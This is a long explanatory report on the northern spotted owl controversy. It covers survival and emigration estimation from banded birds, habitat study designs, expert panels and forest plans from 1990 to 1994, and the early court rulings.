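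Surveying the same places before and after logging removes some of the problem, because logging doesn't change how steep a hillside is. Suppose the logged tracts go from 8 pairs of owls to 3, while unlogged tracts go from 12 to 10 over the same years. Comparing the two groups after logging shows seven fewer pairs in the logged tracts, and comparing the logged tracts before and after shows a loss of five. Subtracting the two pairs lost in the unlogged tracts leaves a loss of three, which is the best of these estimates of logging's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

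Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, tested how much the choice of design affects results. Using 49 environmental datasets, they made about 1,000 comparisons of the estimates that different designs would have given for the same effect. Randomized experiments, and studies with both a control group and measurements from before the change, were usually less biased than simpler designs. The choice of design changed whether a result was statistically significant in about 30 percent of cases, but two designs very rarely gave significant effects in opposite directions.

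That record gives some support to using simple comparisons of old and young forest to judge whether old forest helps owls, but less support to any particular estimate of how much it helps. Stronger designs are also uncommon in conservation generally. Christie and colleagues found them in only 23 percent of 4,260 studies of conservation measures. A randomized trial on the owl would have required choosing occupied territories at random and logging them.

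### Owls can stay in places where they do badly

Even a true preference may be a poor guide to what a species needs, because animals sometimes choose places where they die young or fail to breed. Milligan and colleagues therefore measured both where sage-grouse chose to be and how well their nests and broods survived, and mapped the two separately. In some areas the birds chose ground where their nests or chicks did poorly. The best places also changed during the season. Avoiding predators seemed to matter most while the birds were nesting and the chicks could not fly, and food mattered more later in summer.

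Habit is one reason animals may live in habitat where they breed poorly. Milligan and colleagues cite earlier work on sage-grouse that kept returning to nest on burned land, where fewer of their nests succeeded. Adult spotted owls are also very faithful to their territories. An owl in a heavily logged area may have settled there before the logging and stayed, so its presence is weak evidence that a young owl could settle and breed there today.

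*Nest density drives productivity in chestnut-collared longspurs* cites the ecologist Van Horne's warning against judging habitat by how many animals live there, since dominant animals can keep others out of the best sites and crowd them into worse ones. In the longspurs, which are small grassland birds, habitat affected nest density, but none of the habitat features the researchers measured affected nest survival.

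Judging habitat by the number of owls in it could bias the results toward either side in the dispute. Subordinate owls that cannot get a territory in old forest may settle in young forest, making it look better than it is. Logging may also push displaced adults into the remaining old forest, so that it holds more owls than it can support for long.

A steady number of territorial pairs can also hide a decline among birds without territories. *Quantifying the demographic cost of human-related mortality to a raptor population* describes this in golden eagles. When all the good territories are occupied, adults without one wait as nonbreeding "floaters". Whenever a breeder dies, a floater takes its place, so the number of breeding pairs stays level until the floaters run out. Displaced adults had the same effect in Lamberson's simulations.

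Biologists need birth and death rates to establish whether a forest sustains owls. Surveys of where the owls live are not enough, and deaths are hard to observe.

### Estimating survival from banded birds

A biologist who bands an owl and can't find it the next year doesn't know whether it died or went unseen. Mark-recapture studies use birds that go missing and later reappear to distinguish between these possibilities.

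Imagine that biologists band 1,000 adult owls and search for them in each of the next two years. In truth, 90 percent of the owls survive each year, and each search finds 80 percent of the living ones. The records will then look roughly like this:

| First search | Second search | Number of owls |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | 518 |
| Found | Missed | 202 |
| Missed | Found | 130 |
| Missed | Missed | 150 |

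In the first search, searchers find 720 of the 1,000 owls. Survival would be 72 percent only if every missing bird had died. A year later, they find 648 owls, all of which must have been alive during the first search. Searchers had found 518 of those 648 the first time, so they find an estimated 80 percent of living owls. If the 720 owls were 80 percent of those alive at the first search, then 900 were alive, and survival was 90 percent.

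The standard version of this calculation is the Cormack-Jolly-Seber model. It calculates the probability of each banded bird's record for given rates of survival and detection, then finds the rates that best fit all the records. For example, if the survival rate is 0.9 and the detection rate is 0.8, a bird that is missed once and then seen again has survived twice, been missed once and been seen once, so the probability of its record is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.13. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) describes a later form of the model with two linked parts, one for whether the bird is alive and one for whether anyone sees it. This makes it easier to let survival and detection differ from bird to bird.

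*From detections to demography* (Yanco, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) lists six assumptions behind the basic model. The model assumes that all marked animals present at a given time are equally easy to detect and equally likely to survive, that bands stay on and observers read them correctly, and that each round of searching is short compared with the time between rounds. It also assumes that one animal's fate does not depend on another's and that any animal that leaves does so for good.

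Real owls may not meet several of the survival model's assumptions. A pair shares a territory, so fire or logging can affect both birds at once. Shy owls are harder to find than bold ones. Statisticians can relax most of the assumptions by adding terms to the model, but each term needs data to support it. Permanent departure is the hardest problem because the basic model allows for it but counts every bird that leaves as dead.

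### Why birds that leave look like birds that died

The model treats owls that leave the study area the same as owls that die, so it estimates "apparent survival", which is true survival multiplied by the chance that a surviving bird stays. If 90 percent of owls survive and 10 percent of the survivors leave, apparent survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Searching the study area more thoroughly does not correct for the owls that left.

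Biologists in Catalonia measured the bias from permanent emigration in Bonelli's eagle, a long-lived territorial bird like the owl. Over 13 years they banded about 70 percent of the chicks that fledged there, while others monitored the species across nearly all of its range in western Europe. With these data, Badia-Boher, Real and colleagues (2023) compared estimates based on Catalonia alone with estimates that included birds found elsewhere, in *Joint estimation of survival and dispersal effectively corrects the permanent emigration bias*. The conventional method put the chance of permanent departure at about 25 percent, but the estimate was about 40 percent with records from the wider region.

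Correcting for emigration raised the estimated survival of females that had not yet bred by 4 to 6 percentage points, even using only records from Catalonia. It hardly changed the estimates for males, which travel less far, or for breeding adults. The margins of error on these increases were wide and included zero. According to earlier work cited by Badia-Boher and colleagues, an increase of about 8 percent in nonbreeder survival would be enough to turn this eagle population from shrinking to self-sustaining. An error of that size is quite possible, so a biologist who ignored emigration could report a decline that was not happening.

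The owl data from Six Rivers have the same weakness, for adults as well as young birds. Among radio-tracked adults in northwestern California, one bird left permanently in 60 bird-years, which taken at face value means that about 1.7 percent of adults leave each year. Dividing the apparent survival of 0.903 by 0.983, the proportion that stay, gives a true survival of 0.918. The table below shows the values of λ that result from using this figure in the equation from the previous section, with each of the two estimates of first-year survival.

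| First-year survival | Adult survival | λ | Owls left from 100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.138 | 0.903 | 0.947 | 58 |
| 0.138 | 0.918 | 0.962 | 68 |
| 0.290 | 0.903 | 0.991 | 91 |
| 0.290 | 0.918 | 1.007 | 107 |

Both corrections are plausible, and together they turn a loss of 5 percent a year into slight growth. Zisa's suspicion was therefore reasonable for this one study area.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the owls at Six Rivers were doing well. The higher figure for first-year survival came from only 17 birds. The figure for adult departures is based on one departure in 60 bird-years, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. An adult's departure from its territory also causes no error if the bird settles elsewhere in the study area, where observers can still find it.

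Some possible errors would instead make λ too high. If nesting females are easier to find than females that do not nest that year, the recorded average number of young per female will be too high. If the true average at Six Rivers were a quarter lower than the recorded one, the first λ in the table would fall from 0.947 to 0.936.

Radio transmitters let biologists tell whether an owl has died or emigrated, because they can follow a tagged owl past the edge of the study area and find its body if it dies. The later analyses that corrected for emigration in this way and still found a decline are better evidence than the Six Rivers estimate because they directly address the main objection.

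Radios can also introduce errors. Stevens, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack satellite transmitters reduce survival but not nesting propensity or success*, found that the devices reduced the survival of greater sage-grouse. The result may not apply to owls, because sage-grouse live on the ground and satellite tags differ from the radios of the 1980s. But if radios did harm young owls, tagged birds would survive at a lower rate than untagged ones, and a correction based on them would remove only part of the bias.

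Newer equipment has reduced the problem but not ended it. Yanco and colleagues describe Motus, a network of about 2,300 automatic receivers in 34 countries that has tracked more than 61,000 tagged animals, many of them far from where they were caught. But researchers can mistake a dead battery, or a flight through a region with no receivers, for a bird's death. If two populations migrate by different routes, the one that passes fewer receivers will seem to have lower survival.

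### When departures change from year to year

If owls leave a study area at a steady rate, survival estimates will be too low by about the same amount every year. This shouldn't create a false trend in survival, but a change in the rate can.

Weldy, Lesmeister and Epps (2022), in *Emigration effects on estimates of age‐ and sex‐specific survival of two sciurids*, studied Humboldt's flying squirrels and Townsend's chipmunks, both of which spotted owls eat, in stands more than 400 years old in Oregon's H. J. Andrews Experimental Forest. Over nine autumns they caught 1,403 squirrels and 4,394 chipmunks. To account for emigration, they estimated how many animals moved in each year, assumed that as many moved out, and divided apparent survival by the share that stayed. The correction was small in some years and large in others, and without it researchers could miss real changes in survival over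 time.

Their assumption that arrivals and departures would roughly balance suited their site. The traps stood inside a large, unbroken old forest, where squirrels could move freely across the edge of a trapping grid. Owl study areas in the 1980s often had logging in or around them, which could upset the balance. Owls might leave logged territories without others arriving to replace them, or many displaced owls might move in from adjacent logged land.

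If logging drove more adult owls out of a study area each year, their apparent survival would fall even if no more of them were dying. A falling estimate therefore would not by itself show that adults were surviving less well as the years went by. Displacement would still harm the owls, because displaced adults compete with the young for territories. More radio-tracking would be needed to tell whether more adults were dying or leaving.

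### Stable counts and failing populations

Researchers can count owls at known sites without determining which missing birds died and which moved away. But owls arriving from elsewhere can mask a local population's failure to replace its losses.

In the Finnish study *Grazed wet meadows are sink habitats for the southern dunlin*, Pakanen, Aikio and colleagues (2016) followed about 45 pairs of this small wading bird on the northern Baltic coast. They protected the nests from trampling by cattle, banded adults and chicks, and compared three ways of calculating λ, the population growth rate.

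| Method | λ | Includes birds from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of pairs | 1.00 | Yes |
| Survival of banded birds plus all new arrivals | 1.019 | Yes |
| Local births and deaths only | 0.912 | No |

The population looked like a conservation success from the counts, and Finnish authorities had treated it as one. Local births and deaths alone would shrink it by nearly 9 percent a year, leaving about 40 of every 100 birds after ten years. Immigrants made up the difference. About 10 joined each year, slightly more than the number of local chicks that returned to breed.

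Pakanen and colleagues faced the same objection as the owl biologists, that their survival estimate might be too low because some birds had left rather than died. They calculated that the population could be sustaining itself only if about a tenth of the adults, or a comparable share of the young, were leaving every year. But adults rarely moved even between neighboring meadows, and nobody had ever seen one of the banded birds breeding outside the area, although other researchers closely watched the populations there. The team concluded that the birds were dying faster than they were breeding.

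The equation for λ at Six Rivers leaves out immigrants, so it belongs in the table's last row. It estimates whether the local owls could replace themselves, not whether a surveyor would count fewer owls next year. Even if the λ of 0.947 is correct, the number of occupied sites could hold steady for a while if young owls kept arriving from other forests.

Within the northern spotted owl's range, nearly every immigrant to one forest is an emigrant from another, so movement can sustain one population only by drawing owls from others. If true births fell short of true deaths across the range, the total population would shrink. This is a good reason to combine studies from many areas instead of arguing over one. Combining them does not remove the emigration bias, however, because an owl that leaves a study area for unmonitored forest still looks dead in the records.

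### Choosing a method before seeing the answer

The four values of λ for Six Rivers all come from the same population, and a competent biologist could defend any of them. Analysts of banding data, like modelers, have to make choices that affect the result, such as which years to include and whether to correct for emigrants. Each side had a motive to prefer one value, because the dispute was over billions of board feet of timber.

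Analysts with nothing at stake can disagree almost as much. In *Same data, different analysts*, 174 teams were given ecological data and each answered a set question in whatever way it thought best. One question was whether young blue tits grow less when they share a nest with more siblings. On average the teams found that they did, but individual results ranged from a large effect to none, and a few were statistically significant in the opposite direction. The other question was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

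Peer reviewers rated each team's methods without seeing its findings, and they were no more likely to rate an analysis poorly if its result was far from the average. An opponent could therefore have picked a convenient answer about grass and seedlings and truthfully said that qualified reviewers had found nothing unusual in the methods behind it.

*Towards open, reliable, and transparent ecology and evolutionary biology* recommends preregistration, in which researchers describe their planned study in a public document that they cannot later alter, before they collect or explore the data. This guards against self-deception as well as dishonesty, since people who try several analyses tend to remember the one that worked. For a banding study, the plan could specify which areas and years to use, how to estimate first-year survival, and how to correct for owls that leave. Rival analysts could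 debate these choices before anyone knew which ones would favor the timber industry.

Another remedy is to run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results, as the table for Six Rivers does on a very small scale. Readers can then see which conclusions hold in every case and which depend on a single decision. But it is hard to agree on which combinations are reasonable, and in a lawsuit each side would want to add its own.

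Neither remedy supplies missing facts. If every analyst had agreed beforehand to treat vanished owls as dead, they would have reached the same estimate of λ, and it would still have been too low. Researchers had to follow the young owls to find out how many had left Six Rivers alive.

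## Expert panels and the forest plans they wrote

Officials had to decide where to allow logging before biologists agreed on how fast the owl was declining. Between 1988 and 1993 they turned to three groups of experts. The Interagency Scientific Committee wrote a single plan for the owl. A panel of four scientists then gave Congress a range of choices for managing the old forests. A much larger team later drew up ten options for President Clinton, who based the Northwest Forest Plan on one of them.

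### The 1990 plan for the owl

The Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Park Service chartered the Interagency Scientific Committee in October 1988. The date is from *The Northwest Forest Plan* (Tuchmann, Connaughton and colleagues, 1996), an official history by staff of the office that helped carry out the later plan. The committee had 17 members, including a core team of six led by the Forest Service biologist Jack Ward Thomas, and published its strategy in April 1990.

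The committee proposed large reserves called habitat conservation areas to replace the Forest Service's small, scattered ones. Each would ideally have room for at least 20 pairs of owls and lie no more than 12 miles from the next. Where there wasn't enough forest for 20 pairs, the committee accepted smaller reserves no more than 7 miles apart. It allowed no logging in any of the reserves until someone demonstrated another way to keep the owl population viable. The 20-pair and 12-mile figures were based partly on the simulations of clustered territories.

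Young owls also had to cross the land between reserves, so the committee devised the 50-11-40 rule for that land. In each quarter township, a block of nine square miles, the rule required 50 percent of the forested land to have trees averaging at least 11 inches in diameter at breast height and a canopy closure of at least 40 percent. Nine square miles is 5,760 acres, so a completely forested block needed 2,880 acres in this condition. If 3,500 acres qualified, loggers could cut 620 of them. If only 2,500 did, loggers had to leave them all standing and wait for younger trees to grow. The rule therefore reduced logging most where the agencies had recently clearcut a lot of land or where trees grew sparsely.

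In *Alternatives for Management of Late-Successional Forests of the Pacific Northwest*, Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (1991) estimated that federal forests in the owl's range could yield 3.4 billion board feet of timber a year under the existing forest plans, but only 2.0 billion under the committee's full strategy. The reserves accounted for about 65 percent of the reduction. The 50-11-40 rule accounted for the rest, roughly half a billion board feet a year.

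Giving up that half billion seems to have made the owl much safer. Johnson and colleagues rated the owl's chance of long-term survival under the full strategy as high, meaning over 90 percent. Without the 50-11-40 rule they expected about even odds, though they had not studied that case closely. They also rated a weaker strategy with reserves for 15 pairs, 16 miles apart, and no special rule for the land between. It would have reduced the timber harvest by only about a quarter as much, but they put the owl's chance at less than even. Since the weaker strategy changed three things at once, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from having 15 pairs in a reserve instead of 20.

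The committee had much less evidence for the 50-11-40 rule than for the spacing of its reserves. In 1991, Johnson and colleagues still listed the rule among the new techniques that needed monitoring and described effective monitoring programs as "almost nonexistent".

The strategy also depended on both timber agencies following it. The Forest Service said in October 1990 that its logging would be "not inconsistent" with the committee's recommendations. The Bureau of Land Management adopted its own plan, which allowed more cutting.

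### A range of choices for Congress

In May 1991 two House committees asked four scientists for maps of the old forests, several ways of protecting them, and an estimate of how much each would reduce the timber harvest. The scientists, who became known as the "Gang of Four", were the forest management specialist K. Norman Johnson, the ecologist Jerry Franklin, the Yale forestry dean John Gordon, and Thomas. They briefed Congress in late July and published their report in October.

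More than 180 specialists from federal and state agencies helped with the mapping and evaluation. The panel excluded agency managers unless they had unique knowledge of the forests. The mapping teams spent little time arguing over definitions of old growth. They considered any stand that a team member knew about or that appeared in one of several sets of maps, including those of the Audubon Society and the Wilderness Society. They rarely had time to check the maps on the ground. The panel was confident about the general areas but not the exact boundaries, though it thought them good enough for an interim plan of up to three years.

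The panel classed 5.7 million acres of federal land as the most significant old forest and another 2.3 million acres as significant. These blocks included some young and cutover stands. Members of the 1990 committee then checked the most significant areas against the committee's standards for owls and added land where the areas fell short. The new network held about 25 percent more known owl pairs than the 1990 reserves, so at least a fifth of its pairs had been outside those reserves, where the 1990 strategy let logging continue under the 50-11-40 rule. The committee had accepted that some of the owls alive at the time would lose their forest.

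The panel used these maps to build 14 alternatives, ranging from one that favored timber to one that protected all the old forest. For 11 of them, it considered three ways of logging the land outside the reserves. Version A kept the 50-11-40 rule and left a few large trees, dead trees and fallen logs on each acre. Version C also required at least 180 years between harvests, so loggers could cut no more than an eighteenth of the available forest in a decade.

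The panel rated the chances of the owl and other wildlife on a seven-point scale. "Medium" meant about a 50 percent chance of success over a century or longer, and "high" meant over 90 percent. The table gives some of the results.

| Alternative | Owl population | Network of old forest | Habitat for sensitive fish | Harvest (billion board feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High timber yield | Very low | Very low | Very low | 5.1 |
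| Existing forest plans | Low | Very low | Very low to low | 3.4 |
| 1990 owl strategy, version A | High | Medium low | Low | 2.0 |
| Most significant old forest and added owl areas, version A | High | Medium | Medium low | 1.7 |
| The same with stream protection, version A | High | Medium | Medium high | 1.3 |
| All significant old forest, added owl areas and stream protection, version C | Very high | Very high | Very high | 0.8 |

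From 1980 to 1989, loggers cut an average of 4.5 billion board feet a year from these forests. Only the first alternative would have kept up that rate, and the panel gave the owl a very low chance of survival under it.

The findings in the third row also undermined the Forest Service's use of the owl as an indicator species. The panel concluded that a plan could be good for the owl and still leave salmon streams and much of the old-growth community at risk. The 1990 committee had not failed, since its task was to save the owl, but a plan for the owl could no longer be treated as a plan for the whole forest.

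These ratings were expert judgments, made without sophisticated models because most of the species lacked the data for them. The panel expected further analysis to move a rating by no more than one step, but one step could be the difference between an even chance and a worse one. The ratings were clearer than the Forest Service's 1988 ratings, which had no probabilities attached. But the panel's high rating for the strategy Thomas had helped write wasn't an independent test, because he was now grading it himself and ten members of the 1990 committee had assisted the panel.

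The panel ended its report by telling Congress that "the process of democracy must go forward from here". It did not recommend any of the 14 alternatives, but it did urge Congress to bar new timber sales, at least for the time being, from whatever reserves Congress adopted. Tuchmann and colleagues' statement that the panel made no recommendations is therefore only partly right. The panel also suggested that under several of the more protective alternatives, the Fish and Wildlife Service might be able to take the owl off the threatened list in much of its range. Congress never passed a long-term plan, and the task went to the next president.

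### The 1993 team

President Clinton held a conference on the dispute in Portland, Oregon, on April 2, 1993, and gave his cabinet 60 days to produce a plan. Officials assembled the Forest Ecosystem Management Assessment Team, more than 100 specialists led by a Forest Service researcher. More than 500 other people helped. In its 1993 report, the team offered ten options, and Clinton chose Option 9.

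The 1993 Forest Ecosystem Management Assessment Team had narrower instructions than the 1991 panel. Court orders had stopped federal timber sales across the region, and the Clinton administration wanted a plan that would persuade judges to lift the orders. It asked the team for options that had a medium to high probability of maintaining about 1,400 species that depended on old forest and, within that limit, provided the greatest economic and social benefit.

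In 1991 Congress could see what it would get by accepting a low chance of survival for the owl. The 1993 instructions ruled out such a plan before the team started work, with good reason, since an option that broke the law would have kept the timber sales frozen. But the laws didn't state what probability of survival was enough, so the officials who gave the instructions were partly making a policy choice when they set the standard at "medium to high." A reader who saw only the ten options could easily mistake that choice for a biological finding.

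### How a panel turns opinions into a score

No one had banded or modeled most of the 1,400 species, so forecasts for them had to come largely from experts' judgment. A single grade, such as "medium", hides how unsure an expert is. Another method is to have each expert divide 100 points among several possible outcomes. In the hypothetical example below, four experts judge how one forest plan would affect an owl population over a century.

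| Expert | Well distributed | Surviving with large gaps | Only in isolated refuges | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Three of the experts gave extinction no points and D gave it 20, for an average of 5. Four experts who agreed that extinction was unlikely but possible, and who each wrote down 70, 20, 5 and 5, would have produced the same averages. A panel that publishes only its averages therefore conceals whether its members agreed.

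The choice of experts can also decide the result. If the government requires an average of at least 80 points for "well distributed", the plan fails. Replacing D with someone who agrees with A would raise the average to 82.5, and the plan would pass without any new evidence about owls.

An average score of 70 summarizes the experts' opinions, whereas a population model uses birth and death rates to calculate the share of simulated populations that survive. Experts may know things that a model leaves out, but their score is very hard to check. If the owl does well for a century, scores of 70 and 95 will both look reasonable. If 100 species had all scored 70, one could count whether about 70 of them ended up well distributed, but that test would be weakened by the fact that one bad fire or a change in climate could harm many of the species together.

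Johnson and colleagues' scores also depend on the assumption that the government would adopt each alternative permanently. For species other than the owl, they rated only the habitat on federal land because salmon and seabirds can also die out from causes elsewhere, so a high score for one of these species doesn't mean that it is safe.

Someone must then decide which outcomes count as success. The Forest Service's viability rule required well-distributed populations, so the plan in the example scores 70 under it. If the goal is only to prevent extinction, the first three columns all count and the same plan scores 95. Tuchmann and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the 1993 team's work, which had to satisfy both the viability rule and the Endangered Species Act, which aims to prevent extinction.

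The 1991 panel defined "medium" on its rating scale as roughly a 50 percent chance, but added that this rating did not meet the requirement for well-distributed populations. Biologists who used the scale were therefore applying a legal standard as well as a biological one. This is defensible, since Congress needed to know which plans might be lawful, and the panel printed its definitions. But two biologists with the same forecast could give different ratings if they disagreed about how large a gap in the owl's range was acceptable.

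### Closed meetings and the advisory committee law

The 1993 team held no public hearings and did not meet with outsiders, because officials thought 60 days left no time for either. People could write to the team or speak to an official from the Interior Department, and a special group passed their comments to the right specialist. The 1991 panel worked almost as fast but still heard from environmental groups, the timber industry and timber towns.

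Tuchmann and colleagues, who worked for the administration and broadly admired the plan, trace much of the later criticism to this decision. The federal land managers who would have to carry out the plan, along with many local officials and residents, believed the team had not properly considered what they knew.

A timber industry group sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law meant to limit the influence of special interests and let the public see who is advising the government. The act applies to groups that advise the president or a federal agency and have at least one member who isn't a full-time federal employee. Such a group must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, keep minutes and let the public inspect its documents.

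Nearly everyone on the team was a federal employee, but five members were professors at universities in the region. The government, which had them under contract, argued that their presence did not make the team an advisory committee. In *Northwest Forest Resource Council v. Espy* (1994), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the professors were still state employees, so the law on advisory committees applied, and that the team had not met its requirements.

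Jackson did not stop the administration from using the team's work. An unnamed official told the Washington Post that the ruling "slaps us on the wrists and allows us to move forward", and High Country News' *judge chastises forest plan defendant* reports that Jackson rebuked the government's lawyers over the remark. In an Alabama case from the same period, a court went further and barred the government from using a report by four scientists who had advised the Fish and Wildlife Service on whether to list a sturgeon as endangered. The scientists were supposed to report separately but had written the report together.

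The administration's main defense of the closed meetings was that the public could comment later. The team's report became the basis for a draft environmental impact statement, and officials took comments on the draft for 90 days, received nearly 110,000 and held three hearings. The judge who upheld the forest plan in December 1994 accepted that this made up for the closed meetings. That seems fair as a legal remedy, but it was less useful to anyone who wanted to question the experts while they were still choosing which options to develop, because the president had already picked one by the time the hearings began.

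The ruling also made federal lawyers worry that other groups might break the same law, so they told officials to withdraw from many local committees, a result few supporters of open government can have wanted. Federal members had to resign, for example, from the board of the Applegate Partnership on the Oregon-California border, where loggers, environmentalists and federal staff had learned to work together. The government chartered 13 official advisory committees that September, but some local groups disliked them because each member had to represent a category such as industry or the environment.

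An appeals court later applied the same law to another panel of forest scientists. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Old growth forest study group subject to advisory committee act* (1997) describes an 18-member group that the Forest Service assembled to study old growth in California's Sierra Nevada. A district court had exempted the group, reasoning that it existed to advise Congress because Congress had paid for the study. The appeals court reversed that decision in December 1996. The law appears not to cover a panel that a congressional committee sets up for itself, like the one in 1991, so that panel's openness was voluntary.

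### What the Northwest Forest Plan adopted

Two cabinet departments approved the plan on April 13, 1994. The Regional Ecosystem Office's *Document Library* lists the plan's two main parts, a record of decision and a set of standards and guidelines for land managers. The plan divided 24.4 million acres of federal land in the owl's range into seven categories.

| Category | Million acres | Main purpose |
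|---|---|---|
| Areas reserved by Congress | 7.3 | National parks, wilderness and similar land |
| Late-successional reserves | 7.4 | Protecting old forest and letting younger forest grow old |
| Managed late-successional reserves | 0.1 | Protecting certain owl sites and rare species |
| Adaptive management areas | 1.5 | Testing new methods of forestry |
| Administratively withdrawn areas | 1.5 | Recreation, scenery and other uses without scheduled logging |
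| Riparian reserves | 2.6 | Protecting streams, wetlands and unstable slopes |
| Matrix | 4.0 | Most of the scheduled timber harvest |

The matrix was only 16 percent of the land, and part of it could not grow timber. Planners expected sales of about 1.1 billion board feet a year, a quarter of the average harvest in the 1980s. The 1991 panel had estimated similar harvests for several alternatives that protected streams as well as owls. The owl strategy alone would have allowed nearly twice as much, so expected sales were lower partly because the plan also protected fish and other species.

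The 1994 plan's stream rules built on the panel's 1991 proposal. The panel had proposed banning logging within 300 feet of fish-bearing streams and within 150 feet of other permanent streams. The plan used these distances as minimums for its riparian reserves, and widened the reserves where the local trees grew especially tall or the floodplain was broad. For streams that flow only part of the year, the panel had suggested protecting 50 feet on unstable ground, and the plan protected at least 100 feet on each side. Animals could also use the riparian reserves to move between the large reserves.

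The plan left about 2 million of the estimated 8.5 million acres of old forest on federal land in the matrix or the adaptive management areas, where logging could continue. In the late-successional reserves, managers could thin stands less than 80 years old, after a scientific review, to help the stands develop the structure of old growth. The plan's rules also required the agencies to look for rare and little-known species and to protect the places where they found them. The U.S. Forest Service has since said that these rules, despite their shortcomings, added to knowledge of such species.

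The planners expected to make mistakes, so they required monitoring of whether managers followed the rules, whether the rules worked, and whether the assumptions behind them were sound. They expected loggers to cut about 230,000 acres of old forest in the first decade, and the total area of old forest to grow by 600,000 acres as younger stands matured. Moeur, Spies and colleagues (2005), in *Northwest Forest Plan*, found that loggers had cut only a fraction of the 230,000 acres and that the total had grown by about twice as much as expected. Reduced logging can account for at most 230,000 of the extra 600,000 acres. The rest must have come from other errors in the forecast, such as how fast trees would grow or how much forest would burn, or from the difficulty of mapping old forest consistently.

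## How judges used the science, 1988 to 1994

The Northwest Forest Plan had to satisfy judges as well as biologists, because judges had stopped most federal timber sales in the owl's range before President Clinton took office. Swedlow (2003), in *Scientists, Judges, and Spotted Owls*, counts 18 published district court opinions between 1987 and 1994, seven Ninth Circuit rulings and one Supreme Court ruling. The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, a law firm separate from the Sierra Club, brought most of the suits on behalf of local Audubon societies and other environmental groups. Timber companies and logging towns usually joined the cases on the opposing side. Three judges heard most of the disputes about science.

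| Judge | Federal court | Agency | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Zilly | Western Washington | Fish and Wildlife Service | Could it refuse to list the owl? |
| Helen Frye | Oregon | Bureau of Land Management | Did it have to study new evidence about the owl before selling more timber? |
| William Dwyer | Western Washington | Forest Service | Did it have a lawful plan to keep the owl population viable? |

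### A model written for judges

Russell Lande developed his owl model at the request of Andy Stahl, an analyst who worked on the plaintiffs' lawsuits for the Fund. Stahl wanted a scientific paper showing that logging hurt owls, in terms a judge could understand. He found Lande through contacts of his father, a molecular biologist. Lande knew nothing about spotted owls, but he sketched a population model on a napkin, and Stahl put him in touch with people who had studied them. Stahl released a draft of the paper at a press conference in 1985. He then promised the Forest Service not to sue over the paper until the agency had finished its owl plan, if it held back six timber sales.

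This history is a reason to check the model carefully, but Lande did not simply produce what his sponsor wanted. In the draft he assumed an average adult life of about 10 years, much as the Forest Service's modelers did, which corresponds to a yearly survival of 90 percent. In the published version he raised it to 17.25 years, or about 94 percent survival, partly by extrapolating from the body weight and lifespan of other birds. The Forest Service's modelers, using the shorter lifespan, expected 2,500 pairs to die out within 33 years, while Lande, using the longer one, found that the population might be stable or shrinking by as little as 1 percent a year.

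That revision removed most of the decline but did not change Lande's conclusion, which was based on the habitat threshold. Swedlow reports that Lande used figures of 38 percent for the share of national forests in Oregon and Washington covered by old forest, and 44 percent for the share of the Forest Service's designated owl sites that were occupied. Suitable but vacant habitat therefore made up 0.38 × 0.56, or 21 percent, of the landscape. In Lande's model, this is also the minimum share of old forest that owls need to persist. The Forest Service's plan would have reduced old forest below that level. If occupancy were 60 percent, the threshold would drop to 0.38 × 0.40, or about 15 percent, but Lande thought extinction was still likely.

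These calculations were based on little data. Swedlow notes that Lande's data on survival in the second year of life covered only seven owls, and that the spotted owl data in his lifespan estimate covered 69.

The timber industry had about two years to prepare an answer before the first lawsuit. It commissioned a 1987 review of the Forest Service's model by the biologist Mark Boyce, but it did not produce a rival forecast. An industry research group hired Larry Irwin to find out where owls lived. Irwin and his colleagues thought earlier surveys were skewed because researchers had worked from roads on federal land. His team found owls living in second-growth forest. Government and university scientists replied that these birds had been displaced from logged old growth and would not last. Settling that question required more years of fieldwork than the lawsuits allowed.

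Stahl was open about why the owl suited his purpose. In 1988 he told a conference of environmental lawyers that it was "a perfect species to use as a surrogate" for old growth, since it needed a lot of old forest and was close to extinction but could still be saved. He also co-wrote a paper about the models for scientists to read, *Spatial Models and Spotted Owls* (Harrison, Stahl and Doak, 1993). His co-author Daniel Doak had simulated the owl's extinction under the Forest Service's logging plan.

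The Fund at first avoided using the Endangered Species Act because its lawyers feared that Congress would weaken the Act if it threatened too many jobs. They also expected judges to defer to the Fish and Wildlife Service on wildlife more than to agencies that sold timber. A very small Massachusetts group called GreenWorld upset this strategy by petitioning the Service to list the owl. The Service rejected the first attempt because the document did not contain the word "petition", but accepted the second in January 1987. The Fund's lawyers wanted the Service to consider a stronger case, so they then filed their own petition for 28 groups, relying on Lande's paper.

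### 1988: the refusal to list the owl

The Fish and Wildlife Service decided late in 1987 not to list the owl, citing missing data on population trends. The data were poor. The scientific panel that the Audubon Society sponsored in 1986 had said that nobody knew whether the more modest estimates of decline were right. It rejected the steepest estimates because projecting them back just four generations implied a past population of more than 38 million pairs. But the panel still recommended protecting at least 1,500 pairs, with large areas of old forest for each, as a hedge against the uncertainty.

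Mark Shaffer, the Service's own specialist on population viability, had developed the idea of a minimum viable population. Hungerford (1994) reports in *Changing the Management of Public Land Forests* that Shaffer's letter of November 18, 1987, recommended listing the owl. The Service still refused to list it, and 25 environmental groups sued.

In *Northern Spotted Owl v. Hodel*, on November 17, 1988, Judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to list the owl was arbitrary and capricious. His main reason, quoted in *The World's Largest Ecosystem Management Plan* (Blumm, Brown and Stewart-Fusek, 2022), was that the Service had disregarded all the expert opinion on the owl's viability, including its own expert's, and had "merely asserted its expertise in support of its conclusions". Zilly held that an agency could reject unrebutted expert opinion only if it offered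 "a credible alternative explanation".

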